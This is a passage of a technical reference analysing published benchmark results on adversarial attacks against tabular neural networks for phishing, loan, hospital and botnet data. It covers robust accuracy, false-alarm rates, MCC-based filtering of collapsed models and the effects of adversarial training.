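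Adversarial training raises TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing URLs from 11.0% to 91.8%, the highest of the five architectures without augmentation. But the trained model's accuracy over both classes is only 70.0%. Its recall is 99.4%, and its precision (the share of flagged URLs that are phishing) is 62.6%.

Given 1,000 phishing URLs and 1,000 legitimate ones, TabNet flags 994 of the phishing URLs after adversarial training. If those make up 62.6% of everything it flags, it flags about 1,588 URLs in total, 594 of them legitimate. The same calculation gives TabNet only 45 false alarms after standard training. Among the adversarially trained models, STG ranks second, with a robust accuracy of 90.0% and about 218 false alarms. Most people choosing a filter would prefer STG, but TabNet scores higher.

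A model can gain robust accuracy in this way without learning anything about attacks. Suppose that it gives each URL a suspicion score $s(x)$ and flags the URL if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Against a perfect attacker, robust accuracy is

$$R(t)=\Pr\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} s(x+\delta) > t \;\Big|\; y=\text{phishing}\Big],$$

and the false-alarm rate is

$$F(t)=\Pr\big[s(x)>t \;\big|\; y=\text{legitimate}\big].$$

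Both can only rise as $t$ falls. If a phishing URL scores 0.7 and the attacker can lower that to 0.3, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.2, even though the network's weights are the same. At a low enough threshold, the model flags everything and its robust accuracy reaches 100%.

Part of TabNet's 91.8% probably comes from this effect. TabNet's AUC after adversarial training is still 0.947, so it ranks most phishing URLs above most legitimate ones. Raising the threshold would remove many false alarms but lower robust accuracy, and Simonetto and colleagues don't report by how much. A fairer comparison would first set each model's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, say 5%, and then run the attack.

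### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Overall accuracy isn't a good safeguard when one class is rare. A botnet detector that never flags anything is 99.3% accurate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Simonetto and colleagues report for each of the 270 models, uses all four possible outcomes:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} .$$

$TP$ is the number of critical rows the model flags, and $FN$ is the number it misses. $FP$ is the number of other rows it flags, and $TN$ is the number it doesn't flag. An MCC of 1 means every prediction is right, 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the true classes, and −1 means every prediction is wrong. If a model puts every row in one class, the formula becomes 0/0, and the usual convention is to set the MCC to 0.

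For the adversarially trained TabNet, the four counts are 994, 6, 594 and 406, which give an MCC of 0.49. TabNet with standard training has an MCC of 0.89.

The next table shows robust accuracy alongside the measures it does not reflect. The false alarms were calculated for this report from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Dataset | Model | Robust accuracy | Overall accuracy | False alarms per 1,000 | MCC |
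|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabNet, standard | 11.0% | 94.6% | 45 | 0.892 |
| Phishing | TabNet, adversarial | 91.8% | 70.0% | 594 | 0.495 |
| Phishing | TabNet, standard, WGAN data | 95.2% | 61.2% | about 770 | 0.352 |
| Loans | TabNet, adversarial | 0.0% | 79.9% | 0 | 0.000 |
| Loans | TabNet, adversarial, GOGGLE data | 100.0% | 20.1% | 1,000 | 0.000 |
| Hospital | TabNet, adversarial | 58.4% | 10.4% | about 980 | 0.003 |
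| Botnet | STG, standard | 95.3% | over 99.9% | under 1 | 0.967 |
| Botnet | STG, adversarial, TVAE data | 98.3% | 43.6% | about 570 | 0.072 |

The loan model that approves every applicant has a robust accuracy of 0% and the one that rejects every applicant has 100%, although the two are equally useless. The phishing model with WGAN data has the highest robust accuracy of all 70 phishing models, but it blocks about three quarters of legitimate URLs.

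The hospital model predicts death for nearly every real patient, but CAA can still find altered rows that the model labels as survivors. The attack flipped the predictions for about 40% of the patients the model had classified correctly, so a collapsed model's robust accuracy isn't always close to 0% or 100%. A middling score like 58.4% is especially misleading because it doesn't look suspicious.

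### What the leaderboard shows

The project's public leaderboard lists MCC, precision and overall accuracy next to the robustness scores, so a careful reader can spot a collapsed model. But a June 2024 screenshot in the preprint by Simonetto and colleagues shows the botnet models sorted by robust accuracy. The first STG entry is the one with TVAE data from the table above. It catches 400 of the 407 botnet rows and raises about 31,000 false alarms. STG with standard training and no synthetic data is further down the list, though it catches 388 botnet rows and raises seven false alarms (both counts are this reference's arithmetic).

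Simonetto and colleagues invite other researchers to submit models and defenses, so the live leaderboard may differ from the 2024 figures used here. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) complain that existing benchmarks for tabular models aren't updated even when researchers discover flaws or release new models. Their own benchmark, which compares models on ordinary prediction, has a team of maintainers to keep it current.

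### Which models collapse, and why

Simonetto and colleagues define a collapse as an MCC of 0, say that they leave collapsed models out of the main text, and report every result in an appendix. Thirty of the 270 models have a printed MCC of 0.000 (this reference's count). In the appendix, they write that collapses happen on the botnet and loan data, but they don't mention the hospital data, which has 13 of the 30.

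A cutoff of exactly zero also lets through models that are almost as bad, such as the hospital TabNet, which has an MCC of 0.003 and appears in the main results table. Such models can distort broader conclusions too. Simonetto and colleagues report that clean recall correlates with robust accuracy after adversarial training, with a coefficient of 1 on the botnet data. Recalculating from the appendix without the models that have an MCC of 0 gives the same figure. But two of the remaining models are TabNets that catch 0.2% and 1.5% of botnet rows, and without them the correlation falls to 0.54 (this reference's arithmetic).

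To find out why models collapse, TabularBench compared synthetic loan data from WGAN, which it considered problematic, with data from TableGAN and CTGAN, which it considered healthy. The distributions of the main features and the labels showed no pattern that set WGAN apart, and a detector could do no better than guess whether rows came from WGAN or TableGAN. The paper concluded that no obvious property of the WGAN rows causes the collapse.

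The paper's tables suggest that the collapses on the loan data came from TabNet rather than the WGAN generator. Both loan models that collapsed with WGAN data are TabNets, while the other four architectures trained normally on the same rows, with MCCs between 0.241 and 0.248 after standard training. TabNet also did badly with the supposedly healthy generators, catching 1.6% of defaults with TableGAN data and 4.2% with CTGAN data. With adversarial training, it collapsed even without synthetic data. Comparing the generators was therefore unlikely to explain much about the collapses.

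These failures may have gone undetected during tuning because TabularBench chose settings that maximize AUC, which doesn't depend on the classification threshold. A model can rank rows well and still put all of them in the same class. Of the 30 models with an MCC of 0, 27 have an AUC of at least 0.63, and several exceed 0.98. The other three, all trained with CTGAN data on the hospital dataset, rank patients worse than chance. Most of the 27 might become usable with a different threshold, but their robust accuracy would then have to be measured again.

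### A filter for the remaining comparisons

Later comparisons need a rule for excluding models like these, but a fixed minimum MCC doesn't work across datasets. A minimum of 0.5 would exclude every hospital model and every loan model, because loan defaults are hard to predict and the best loan model reaches only 0.262. Lowering it to 0.1 would keep the TabNet that blocks three quarters of legitimate URLs.

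This reference therefore uses a relative cutoff. For each dataset, it excludes every model whose MCC is less than two thirds of the best MCC that any architecture reaches with standard training and no augmentation.

| Dataset | Best MCC, standard training | Minimum MCC | Models excluded | TabNets among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.892 | 0.595 | 4 of 70 | 4 |
| Loans | 0.262 | 0.175 | 14 of 70 | 13 |
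| Botnet | 0.974 | 0.649 | 24 of 60 | 9 |
| Hospital | 0.384 | 0.256 | 15 of 70 | 12 |

The two-thirds cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but any cutoff from 0.65 to 0.74 would exclude the same 57 models. These include 38 of the benchmark's 54 TabNets, so any claim about TabNet's robustness rests on the remaining 16.

The filter is strict in some cases. On the botnet data, it excludes RLN trained with CTGAN data, which has an MCC of 0.570. That model flags only about 1.4% of legitimate traffic, but botnet rows are so rare that false alarms still outnumber correct ones by about two to one. Some network operators might accept this. On the loan data, the adversarially trained STG narrowly misses the cutoff, with an MCC of 0.170. It hasn't fully collapsed, but it catches only about one default in six.

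Elsewhere the filter is lenient. On the phishing data, it passes the adversarially trained STG despite 218 false alarms per 1,000 legitimate URLs. It also passes VIME, which has a robust accuracy of 69.8% and about 85 false alarms per 1,000. Part of STG's 20-point lead over VIME may come from flagging URLs more readily, so a careful comparison of two models that pass still requires checking their false alarms. The filter can't be applied to the malware models because Simonetto and colleagues don't report an MCC for them.

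## Which architectures resist attack after ordinary training?

After standard training, STG resists attack best. It has the highest robust accuracy on the phishing, loan and hospital data, and it ties with TabTransformer on the botnet data. TabNet is the most fragile overall, with robust accuracy of 11% or less on all four datasets. The ranking of the other three varies by dataset. RLN, for example, has 94.0% robust accuracy on the botnet data but 0% on the loan data.

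The table gives Simonetto and colleagues' 2024 figures for networks trained only on real rows. All values are percentages, and the last column was calculated for this report.

| Dataset | Network | Clean recall | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Phishing | RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 11 |
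| Phishing | VIME | 92.5 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 54 |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 62 |
| Phishing | TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 12 |
| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 11 |
| Loans | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Loans | VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Loans | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 81 |
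| Loans | TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Hospital | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 61 |
| Hospital | RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 79 |
| Hospital | VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 70 |
| Hospital | STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 82 |
| Hospital | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Botnet | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 100 |
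| Botnet | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96 |
| Botnet | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 43 |
| Botnet | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Performance on clean data does not predict robustness to attack. The five networks catch between 92.5% and 94.4% of phishing URLs before the attack, but only between 8.9% and 58.0% after it. TabNet has the highest AUC of the five on the phishing, loan and botnet data, so choosing a network by AUC would usually mean choosing the least robust one.

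### Weak attacks hide the differences

CPGD barely separates the five networks. All of them keep between 88.5% and 93.3% accuracy on the phishing data, and none of their loan predictions flip. Under CAPGD, accuracy on the phishing data ranges from 10.9% for TabTransformer to 72.6% for STG. The ranking also changes, with VIME fourth under CPGD and second under CAPGD. Across all networks and datasets, CPGD flipped the predictions for 132 rows, and CAPGD flipped those and 6,597 more.

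Step size probably explains most of this. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the loss changes with the gap between the two scores at a rate of $1-p$, which is only 0.01 for a network that is 99% confident. In the formulas in Simonetto et al. (2024), each attack multiplies the raw gradient by its step size, which starts at 0.05 for CPGD and 1.0 for CAPGD. CPGD's first step is therefore 20 times shorter than CAPGD's, and it hardly changes the row when the network is confident.

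CPGD did much better in the paper's 2023 version, where Simonetto and colleagues reported that it cut TabTransformer to 21.8% on the phishing data, RLN to 21.7% and VIME to 54.7%. These networks' clean recall and MOEVA figures match the 2024 ones to the last printed digit, so the networks are probably the same and the attack code changed. The 2023 formula rescales the gradient to length 1 before each step, which would prevent confident networks from stalling the attack. In that version, CPGD even did more damage than CAPGD to RLN and VIME. The CPGD column above therefore reflects a weak implementation of the attack and isn't evidence about the networks.

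On the phishing data, STG leads VIME by 16.3 points under CAPGD but only 1.7 points under MOEVA, though both are strong attacks. Under CAA, which combines them, the lead is 8.5 points. CAPGD and MOEVA each reduce VIME's accuracy to about 56%, but they succeed on partly different rows, so together they reduce it to 49.5%. On STG, CAPGD adds almost nothing to what MOEVA achieves alone.

### Loans

On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy is 53.6%, and the other four networks' is between 0% and 7.9%. All five miss about a third of the bad loans before any attack, so the contrast is clearer in the survival ratio, the share of correctly classified examples that a network still classifies correctly under attack. STG's robust accuracy is lower on loans than on phishing URLs (58.0%), but its survival ratio is higher, at 81% for loans and 62% for URLs.

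The loan rules include several equations, which CAPGD's repair step enforces after every move. When Simonetto and colleagues turned off this step, robust accuracy under CAPGD rose from 6.3% to 30.4% for TabNet and from 2.6% to 17.9% for VIME. Testing only without repair would therefore have made both networks look much more robust than they are.

MOEVA has no such shortcut and must satisfy each equation by mixing and mutating rows. In 2023 Simonetto and colleagues checked how often the rows altered by each attack satisfied each of nine loan rules in attacks on TabTransformer. CAPGD's rows satisfied all five equations every time. MOEVA's rows satisfied one equation 31.7% of the time and another 8.2% of the time. This may be why VIME keeps 24.1% accuracy on the loan data under MOEVA but 2.6% under CAPGD. It can't be the full explanation, because MOEVA did better than CAPGD against TabTransformer,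 the model used in this check.

### The hospital data and a misprinted score

On the hospital data, CAPGD damages every network more than MOEVA does. Four of the five networks score between 45.9% and 63.8% under CAA. TabNet, which has the highest clean recall at 79.7%, falls to 5.3%.

TabularBench reports STG's robust accuracy on this dataset as 50.3% in its main results table but 63.8% in its appendix. The attack paper also reports 63.8%. The 50.3% is probably a copying error, because VIME's score in the neighbouring cell of the main table is also 50.3%.

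The separate results for the two attacks support the higher figure. CAPGD alone lowers STG's score from 77.6% by 12.5 points, and MOEVA alone lowers it by 8.8. Even if the two attacks never flipped the prediction for the same patient, together they would lower the score by 21.3 points, to 56.3% (this report's calculation). A CAA score of 50.3% is lower than that, so this report uses 63.8%. At 63.8% STG ranks first, but at 50.3% it would tie with VIME, well behind RLN's 60.9%.

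### Why did CAPGD fail on botnet traffic?

Testing with a single attack can badly overstate robustness, as the botnet data shows. CAPGD attacked about 1,950 botnet rows across the five networks (this reference's count) and flipped none of them, but MOEVA flipped every row that TabNet had classified correctly and more than half of those that VIME had.

One possible cause is the number of domain rules. If a gradient attack broke each rule with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, its altered row would satisfy all 14 phishing rules 87% of the time, but all 360 botnet rules only 3% of the time. The repair step helps little here, because the botnet rules that Simonetto and colleagues describe are limits, such as the maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes, and not equations.

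The other possible cause is gradient masking. All five networks separate botnet traffic from ordinary traffic almost perfectly, and the loss gradient of a very confident network can round to zero. CAPGD would then not move when it started from the original row. When it started from a random point, only the penalties for broken rules would have a gradient, and following them would make the row valid again without changing its class. Masking could affect all five networks at once, so CAPGD's failure on every architecture doesn't rule it out.

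The best clue comes from BF*, an older search attack that Simonetto and colleagues included for comparison. BF* cuts each numerical feature into 150 bins and searches through changes between them. It uses no gradients and ignores relations between features, yet it reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 13.0% on the botnet data. Valid rows that fool TabNet must therefore be easy to reach, even for an attack that ignores most of the rules. BF* ran for at most 100 iterations, so it probably changed only a few features in each row and left most of the rules undisturbed. Of the 432 alterable features, CAPGD shifts every one that has a gradient. This difference favours the rules as the explanation, though BF* would also succeed against a network with masked gradients. BF* had no effect on VIME, TabTransformer or STG.

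TabNet scores 96.1% on the botnet data against the TabularBench attack that ignores the data's rules, the same as its recall on clean data. This doesn't settle whether TabNet resists the attack, because invalid rows count as failed attacks. The attack may have flipped no rows, or it may have flipped all of them with impossible traffic.

The 2023 paper also reports transfer attacks, in which the attacker alters rows to fool a substitute network and then submits them to the real target. Masked gradients in the target can't stop these attacks. All the transfer attacks on botnet detectors failed, which is weak evidence against masking. But the substitutes were also botnet detectors, with the same rules and possibly the same problem, and the experiment didn't include TabNet.

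A few further checks on the published models would separate the two explanations:

| Check | If gradients are masked | If the rules block the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Run CAPGD without the rules and count flips before testing validity | Few flips | Many flips, nearly all invalid |
| Replace the loss with the gap between the two class scores | The attack starts to work | Little change |
| Compare the gradient at the original row with the direction in which MOEVA moved | Zero, or unrelated | Partly the same direction |

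Examining the rows that CAPGD returned when it failed would also help. If they fool the network but break the rules, the rules caused the failure. Valid rows that the network still flags would be harder to interpret, because they could result from masking or from penalties large enough to outweigh the classification loss and keep the attack close to the original row.

Until someone runs these checks, the rules are the more likely cause. In either case, a gradient attack that changes no predictions gives no evidence of robustness unless a different kind of attack also fails.

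MOEVA's own botnet results also call for some caution. VIME's score of 40.8% varies by 4.7 points between random seeds, while most other scores in the table vary by less than one point. This much variation suggests the search was still making progress when it stopped, and a longer search does lower the scores of both VIME and RLN to about zero. That leaves TabTransformer and STG as the only models that might be robust on this dataset.

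Those two networks have the same clean recall, precision and MCC here, so they may have learned the same simple pattern. If that pattern lies in the 324 features that the attacker can't change, neither CAPGD nor MOEVA could disturb it. One could easily test this by overwriting all 432 alterable features of each botnet row with values from legitimate traffic and checking whether the networks still flag the row. If they do, the protection comes from the unalterable features, and another architecture that relied on the same features would be just as safe.

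### Do the results fit the designs?

STG's lead fits the closed-gate hypothesis, most clearly on the loan data. The lender controls 19 of the 28 loan features, which appears to leave the attacker only nine. If STG closed its gates on most of those nine, its predictions would depend mostly on features a borrower can't alter, but Simonetto and colleagues don't report which gates closed.

The three attacks that work on the loan data also give similar results on STG. BF* leaves it with 53.0%, close to its scores under CAPGD and MOEVA. On the other four networks, BF* is much weaker than CAA, leaving them with between 38.9% and 61.1% when CAA leaves them with almost nothing. On STG it slightly beats CAA, the only one of the 20 cases in which any attack does. So the loans that STG gets wrong under attack seem to be easy to flip, and the rest withstand three different methods at this distance budget.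 This pattern would be expected if STG is insensitive to most of what the attacker can change. Gradient masking would not easily explain it, since MOEVA and BF* use no gradients.

A lower threshold could also produce a high robust accuracy, as it did for some of the TabularBench models. This isn't the reason on the loan data, where STG rejects about 36% of the loans that borrowers went on to repay and the other four networks reject between 35% and 38% (calculated here from the published precision and recall). On the phishing data, the two networks that do best under attack also raise the most false alarms. STG raises about 95 per 1,000 legitimate URLs and VIME about 71, while the three fragile networks raise between 45 and 57, so part of STG and VIME's advantage may come from the threshold. Such small differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of more than 45 points, but only a test at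 equal false-alarm rates would show how much they matter.

STG performs slightly worse on clean data, as the hypothesis predicted. Its AUC is the lowest of the five on both the phishing and loan data, 0.013 below TabNet's in each case.

TabTransformer and RLN have nearly identical results on the phishing data under CAA, 8.9% and 10.8%, from almost the same clean recall. Their designs could explain this if most of the features bypass TabTransformer's attention layers, because both networks would then behave much like an MLP. Simonetto and colleagues don't state how many of the phishing features their code treats as categories, so the size of the bypass is unknown. The similarity may have more to do with the phishing data than with the networks, because TabNet has a completely different design and scores 11.0%, while VIME is close to an ordinary MLP when it classifies a row and scores 49.5%.

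The similarity between TabTransformer and RLN doesn't carry over to the other datasets either. On the hospital data, RLN is 15 points ahead. On the loan data, CAPGD reduces TabTransformer's accuracy to 27.1% and RLN's to 0.2%. Their botnet scores are close after the usual 100 generations of MOEVA, but only TabTransformer's holds up under a longer search. Either the attention layers matter more than expected, or RLN's sparsity makes it a poor proxy for an MLP.

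RLN's results range from 0% on the loan data to 94.0% on the botnet data. This range is weak evidence that a sparse network's robustness depends on whether the attacker can change the few features it uses, because almost any set of scores would fit that explanation. A proper test would list the input features that still have nonzero weights and check how many of them the attacker can change.

VIME was predicted to do modestly better than an MLP because it trains on randomly damaged rows. It does well on the phishing data, but it keeps only 2.4% on the loan data and does worse than RLN on the hospital and botnet data. Any benefit from training on damaged rows is therefore inconsistent across datasets.

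The prediction that TabNet would be fragile has the strongest support. Its sparse masks gave it no visible protection on any of the four datasets. The evidence that the masks cause the fragility is weaker, because MOEVA doesn't consistently beat CAPGD against TabNet.

### Attackers who can't see the network

All the scores in the table are for an attacker who has the network's parameters. In the 2023 transfer experiments, the attacker had no access to RLN, TabTransformer or VIME and used a substitute model to design the attacks. On the phishing and loan data, all three remained vulnerable after standard training, even when the attacker had only a dataset that resembled the training data. Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection, but transfer attacks failed completely when the attacker didn't know the domain rules that relate the features to one another.

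Simonetto and colleagues call TabTransformer the most robust of the three against transfer attacks, but they base this on networks with adversarial training. Among the loan networks with standard training, VIME ranked above TabTransformer in two of the three transfer scenarios. These results are average ranks over very few substitutes, so they are weak evidence for preferring either one.

### Malware

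The malware results give no basis for ranking the five architectures at this attack budget, because the attack hardly lowers any score. Robust accuracy ranges from 93% for STG to 97% for TabNet, but STG also has the lowest recall on clean data and TabNet the highest.

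## What does adversarial training do to each architecture?

Adversarial training makes TabTransformer and RLN much harder to fool, and they lose little performance on clean data. VIME gains a lot of robustness on the botnet data but almost none on the hospital data. STG, the most robust network after standard training, improves only on phishing URLs. TabNet is no longer a usable classifier on any of the four datasets.

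Simonetto and colleagues trained the networks on rows altered by PGD, a method that Madry and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2017. PGD doesn't enforce the domain's rules, so some of the training URLs may have a hostname longer than the whole address. The final test uses CAA, which must produce rows that satisfy those rules.

The table shows each measure before and after adversarial training, for networks trained without synthetic rows. All values are percentages. The survival ratios were calculated for this report, and the last column applies the MCC filter to the adversarially trained network.

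| Dataset | Network | Clean recall | Robust accuracy | Survival ratio | Passes filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 → 93.9 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 10 → 60 | Yes |
| Phishing | RLN | 94.4 → 95.2 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 11 → 59 | Yes |
| Phishing | VIME | 92.5 → 93.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 54 → 75 | Yes |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3 → 94.3 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 62 → 95 | Yes |
| Phishing | TabNet | 93.4 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 12 → 92 | No |
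| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 11 → 95 | Yes |
| Loans | RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 0 → 91 | Yes |
| Loans | VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 4 → 16 | Yes |
| Loans | STG | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 81 → 78 | No |
| Loans | TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 1 → none | No |
| Hospital | TabTransformer | 75.5 → 77.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 61 → 84 | Yes |
| Hospital | RLN | 77.5 → 78.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 79 → 85 | Yes |
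| Hospital | VIME | 72.3 → 72.1 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 70 → 72 | Yes |
| Hospital | STG | 77.6 → 62.6 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 82 → 72 | Yes |
| Hospital | TabNet | 79.7 → 98.4 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 7 → 59 | No |
| Botnet | TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 100 → 100 | Yes |
| Botnet | RLN | 97.8 → 97.3 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 96 → 100 | Yes |
| Botnet | VIME | 95.1 → 95.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 43 → 99 | Yes |
| Botnet | STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 100 → 100 | Yes |
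| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0 → none | No |

Both 2024 papers report these results, so they are a single experiment. On the malware data, where the networks had almost no room to improve, adversarial training changed each network's robust accuracy by at most three points.

The largest real gains are on the loan data. After standard training, CAA flipped the models' predictions for nearly every bad loan that TabTransformer and RLN had caught. After adversarial training, more than 90% of their correct predictions on bad loans withstand the same attack. AUC falls only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.711 for TabTransformer and from 0.719 to 0.716 for RLN. However, TabTransformer now rejects about 45% of the loans that borrowers went on to repay, up from about 38% (calculated here from the published precision and recall).

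After adversarial training, the same two networks reach about 56% accuracy under attack on the phishing data. An attacker using only valid changes can still make roughly two in five of the phishing URLs they catch evade detection, down from nine in ten.

VIME's result on the loans is unusual. Its clean recall hardly changes after adversarial training, it rejects about as many good loans as before, and CAA still flips 84% of the bad loans it catches. Its two-stage training may be the reason. If adversarial training adjusts only the predictor and not the encoder beneath it, the encoder will still magnify the same small changes in the input. This can't be a fixed limit of the design, though, because VIME does far better on the same loans when the training data includes synthetic rows. The result could also come from an unlucky run, since only one network was trained per setting.

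In the TabularBench paper's results table, adversarial training lowers STG's robust accuracy on both the loan and the hospital data, although Simonetto and colleagues write in the paper that it improves robust accuracy in every case. The attack paper describes the results more accurately, warning that adversarial training can lower both clean and robust performance.

### STG and the decision threshold

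Adversarial training lowers STG's robust accuracy on the loan data by 41.5 points, mostly because the network rejects far fewer loans even without an attack. Its clean recall falls from 66.4% to 15.6%, while its survival ratio only moves from 81% to 78%. It now rejects about 6% of good loans, compared with 36% after standard training.

A lender could lower the threshold until STG rejected 36% of good loans again. Simonetto and colleagues don't report an attack at any other threshold, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that the scores of good and bad loans follow two bell curves of equal width. The recall at any false-alarm rate $F$ then follows from the AUC:

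$$\text{recall} = \Phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\big).$$

After adversarial training, STG has an AUC of 0.679. At STG's actual false-alarm rate, the formula gives a recall of 17.8%, close to the 17.2% measured on the full test set, so the assumption seems reasonable here. At a false-alarm rate of 36%, the formula gives a recall of 62%.

Estimating robust accuracy requires another assumption about the attack. It might flip the same share of caught loans at any threshold, or it might lower every bad loan's score by the same amount. The table gives this reference's estimates, in percent, under each assumption, with each network set to reject 36% of good loans.

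| Network | Measured robust accuracy | Good loans rejected | Estimate, same share flipped | Estimate, same drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.3 | 45 | 63 | 63 |
| RLN | 63.0 | 39 | 61 | 61 |
| STG | 12.1 | 6 | 48 | 56 |
| VIME | 10.4 | 35 | 11 | 11 |

At the published thresholds, STG looks about as weak as VIME. Comparing the four networks at equal false-alarm rates wouldn't change their order, but it would put STG much closer to RLN and not far from the 53.6% it had after standard training. In the loan result, adversarial training therefore probably did little to STG's resistance and mainly moved its scores relative to the threshold. VIME's weakness is real, because its threshold barely moved.

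The survival ratio removes the effect of missed rows from robust accuracy, but it still depends on the threshold. If the attack lowers every score by the same amount, STG's estimated ratio rises from 78% to 90% just because the threshold drops, since more of the caught loans then score far enough above it to stay caught.

On the hospital data, STG shifts in the same way but keeps its ranking ability. Its AUC goes from 0.866 to 0.865, its false-alarm rate falls from about 22% to 10%, and its MCC rises to 0.424, the highest of all 70 hospital models. Robust accuracy doesn't reflect these changes and drops by 18.6 points. When the false-alarm rate is set back to 22%, the two estimates of robust accuracy are 56% and 63%, compared with 63.8% after standard training. At that rate, adversarial training gave STG no visible benefit and may have made it slightly less robust.

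On phishing URLs, adversarial training moved the threshold the other way and more than doubled STG's false alarms, from 95 to 218 per 1,000 legitimate URLs. If STG still raised only 95, its robust accuracy would be about 76% to 80% instead of 90.0%. It would still gain around 20 points over standard training, but its lead over VIME would be smaller than in the published scores.

### TabNet fails the filter everywhere

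Without synthetic rows, every adversarially trained TabNet fails the MCC filter. It flags almost nothing on the loan and botnet data and far too much on the phishing and hospital data. Because of these false alarms, its 91.8% on phishing URLs can't be compared with the other networks' scores. At VIME's false-alarm rate, the estimates for TabNet are about 40% under one assumption and 76% under the other, too wide a range to rank it. TabNet's phishing score also depends on a small attack budget, and it fell to 0% when Simonetto and colleagues raised the distance limit from 0.5 to 5.

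Like most collapsed models, these networks can still rank the rows. TabNet's AUC after adversarial training is 0.978 on the botnet data and 0.835 on the hospital data, but its scores for nearly all the rows are on one side of the classification threshold.

Batch normalization could cause this. TabNet uses it to rescale its internal values, and at prediction time the rescaling relies on averages collected during training. If the training batches contain altered rows, those averages may not fit clean ones, and every score could shift in the same direction. The failures are consistent with this explanation, since all four TabNets trained only on unaltered real rows pass the filter, while 38 of the other 50, which trained on altered or synthetic rows, fail it. This is only a guess, but recomputing the averages on clean rows and scoring the test set again would test it without retraining.

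### Can impossible rows protect against possible ones?

In principle, training on impossible rows should be enough. The valid changes are a subset of all the changes within the budget, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;x+\delta\models\Omega} l\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} l\big(h(x+\delta),y\big).$$

A network that withstands every change within the budget also withstands every valid one. But PGD finds only one bad change for each row, which is not the worst and is usually invalid, so the network may remain vulnerable to valid changes. The network may also give up a useful feature to defend against a change that no attacker could make.

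PGD can produce very unrealistic rows. In *CaFA* (2025), only 3.3% of the rows that plain PGD produced on phishing data complied with the mined rules, compared with 54.9% for TabPGD, a version of PGD adapted to tables. Neither attack had access to the rules.

The loan results show that training on impossible rows can still make a network more robust. In TabularBench, the attack that ignores the rules never measurably lowered any loan network's accuracy, presumably because its altered loans break the equations that relate the features. The loans that PGD generates for training probably break them too. Yet training on those loans raised TabTransformer's accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% against an attack that obeys every equation.

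A shorter gradient may explain this, because the gradient's length limits how far any small change can move the gap between the class scores. If training on impossible loans shortens the gradient, valid changes also have less effect. Cutting the loan amount and the instalment together then moves the score less, even though PGD never produced that combination during training. The protection doesn't always carry over, as VIME's 10.4% on the same data shows.

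The phishing data gives another hint. The table compares robust accuracy under TabularBench's two attacks, in percentages.

| Network | Attack without rules, before → after | CAA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 82.5 → 57.8 | 8.9 → 56.7 |
| RLN | 90.1 → 56.6 | 10.8 → 56.2 |
| VIME | 53.3 → 72.7 | 49.5 → 69.8 |
| STG | 59.6 → 90.3 | 58.0 → 90.0 |

Adversarial training makes RLN look much less robust when tested only with the attack that ignores the constraints. Before training, that attack mostly produced impossible URLs, which count as failed attacks. After training, it does almost as much damage as CAA, so most of the URLs that fool the network must be valid. One explanation is that PGD training made RLN resistant to impossible changes, so the attack now has to use changes that a phisher could really make.

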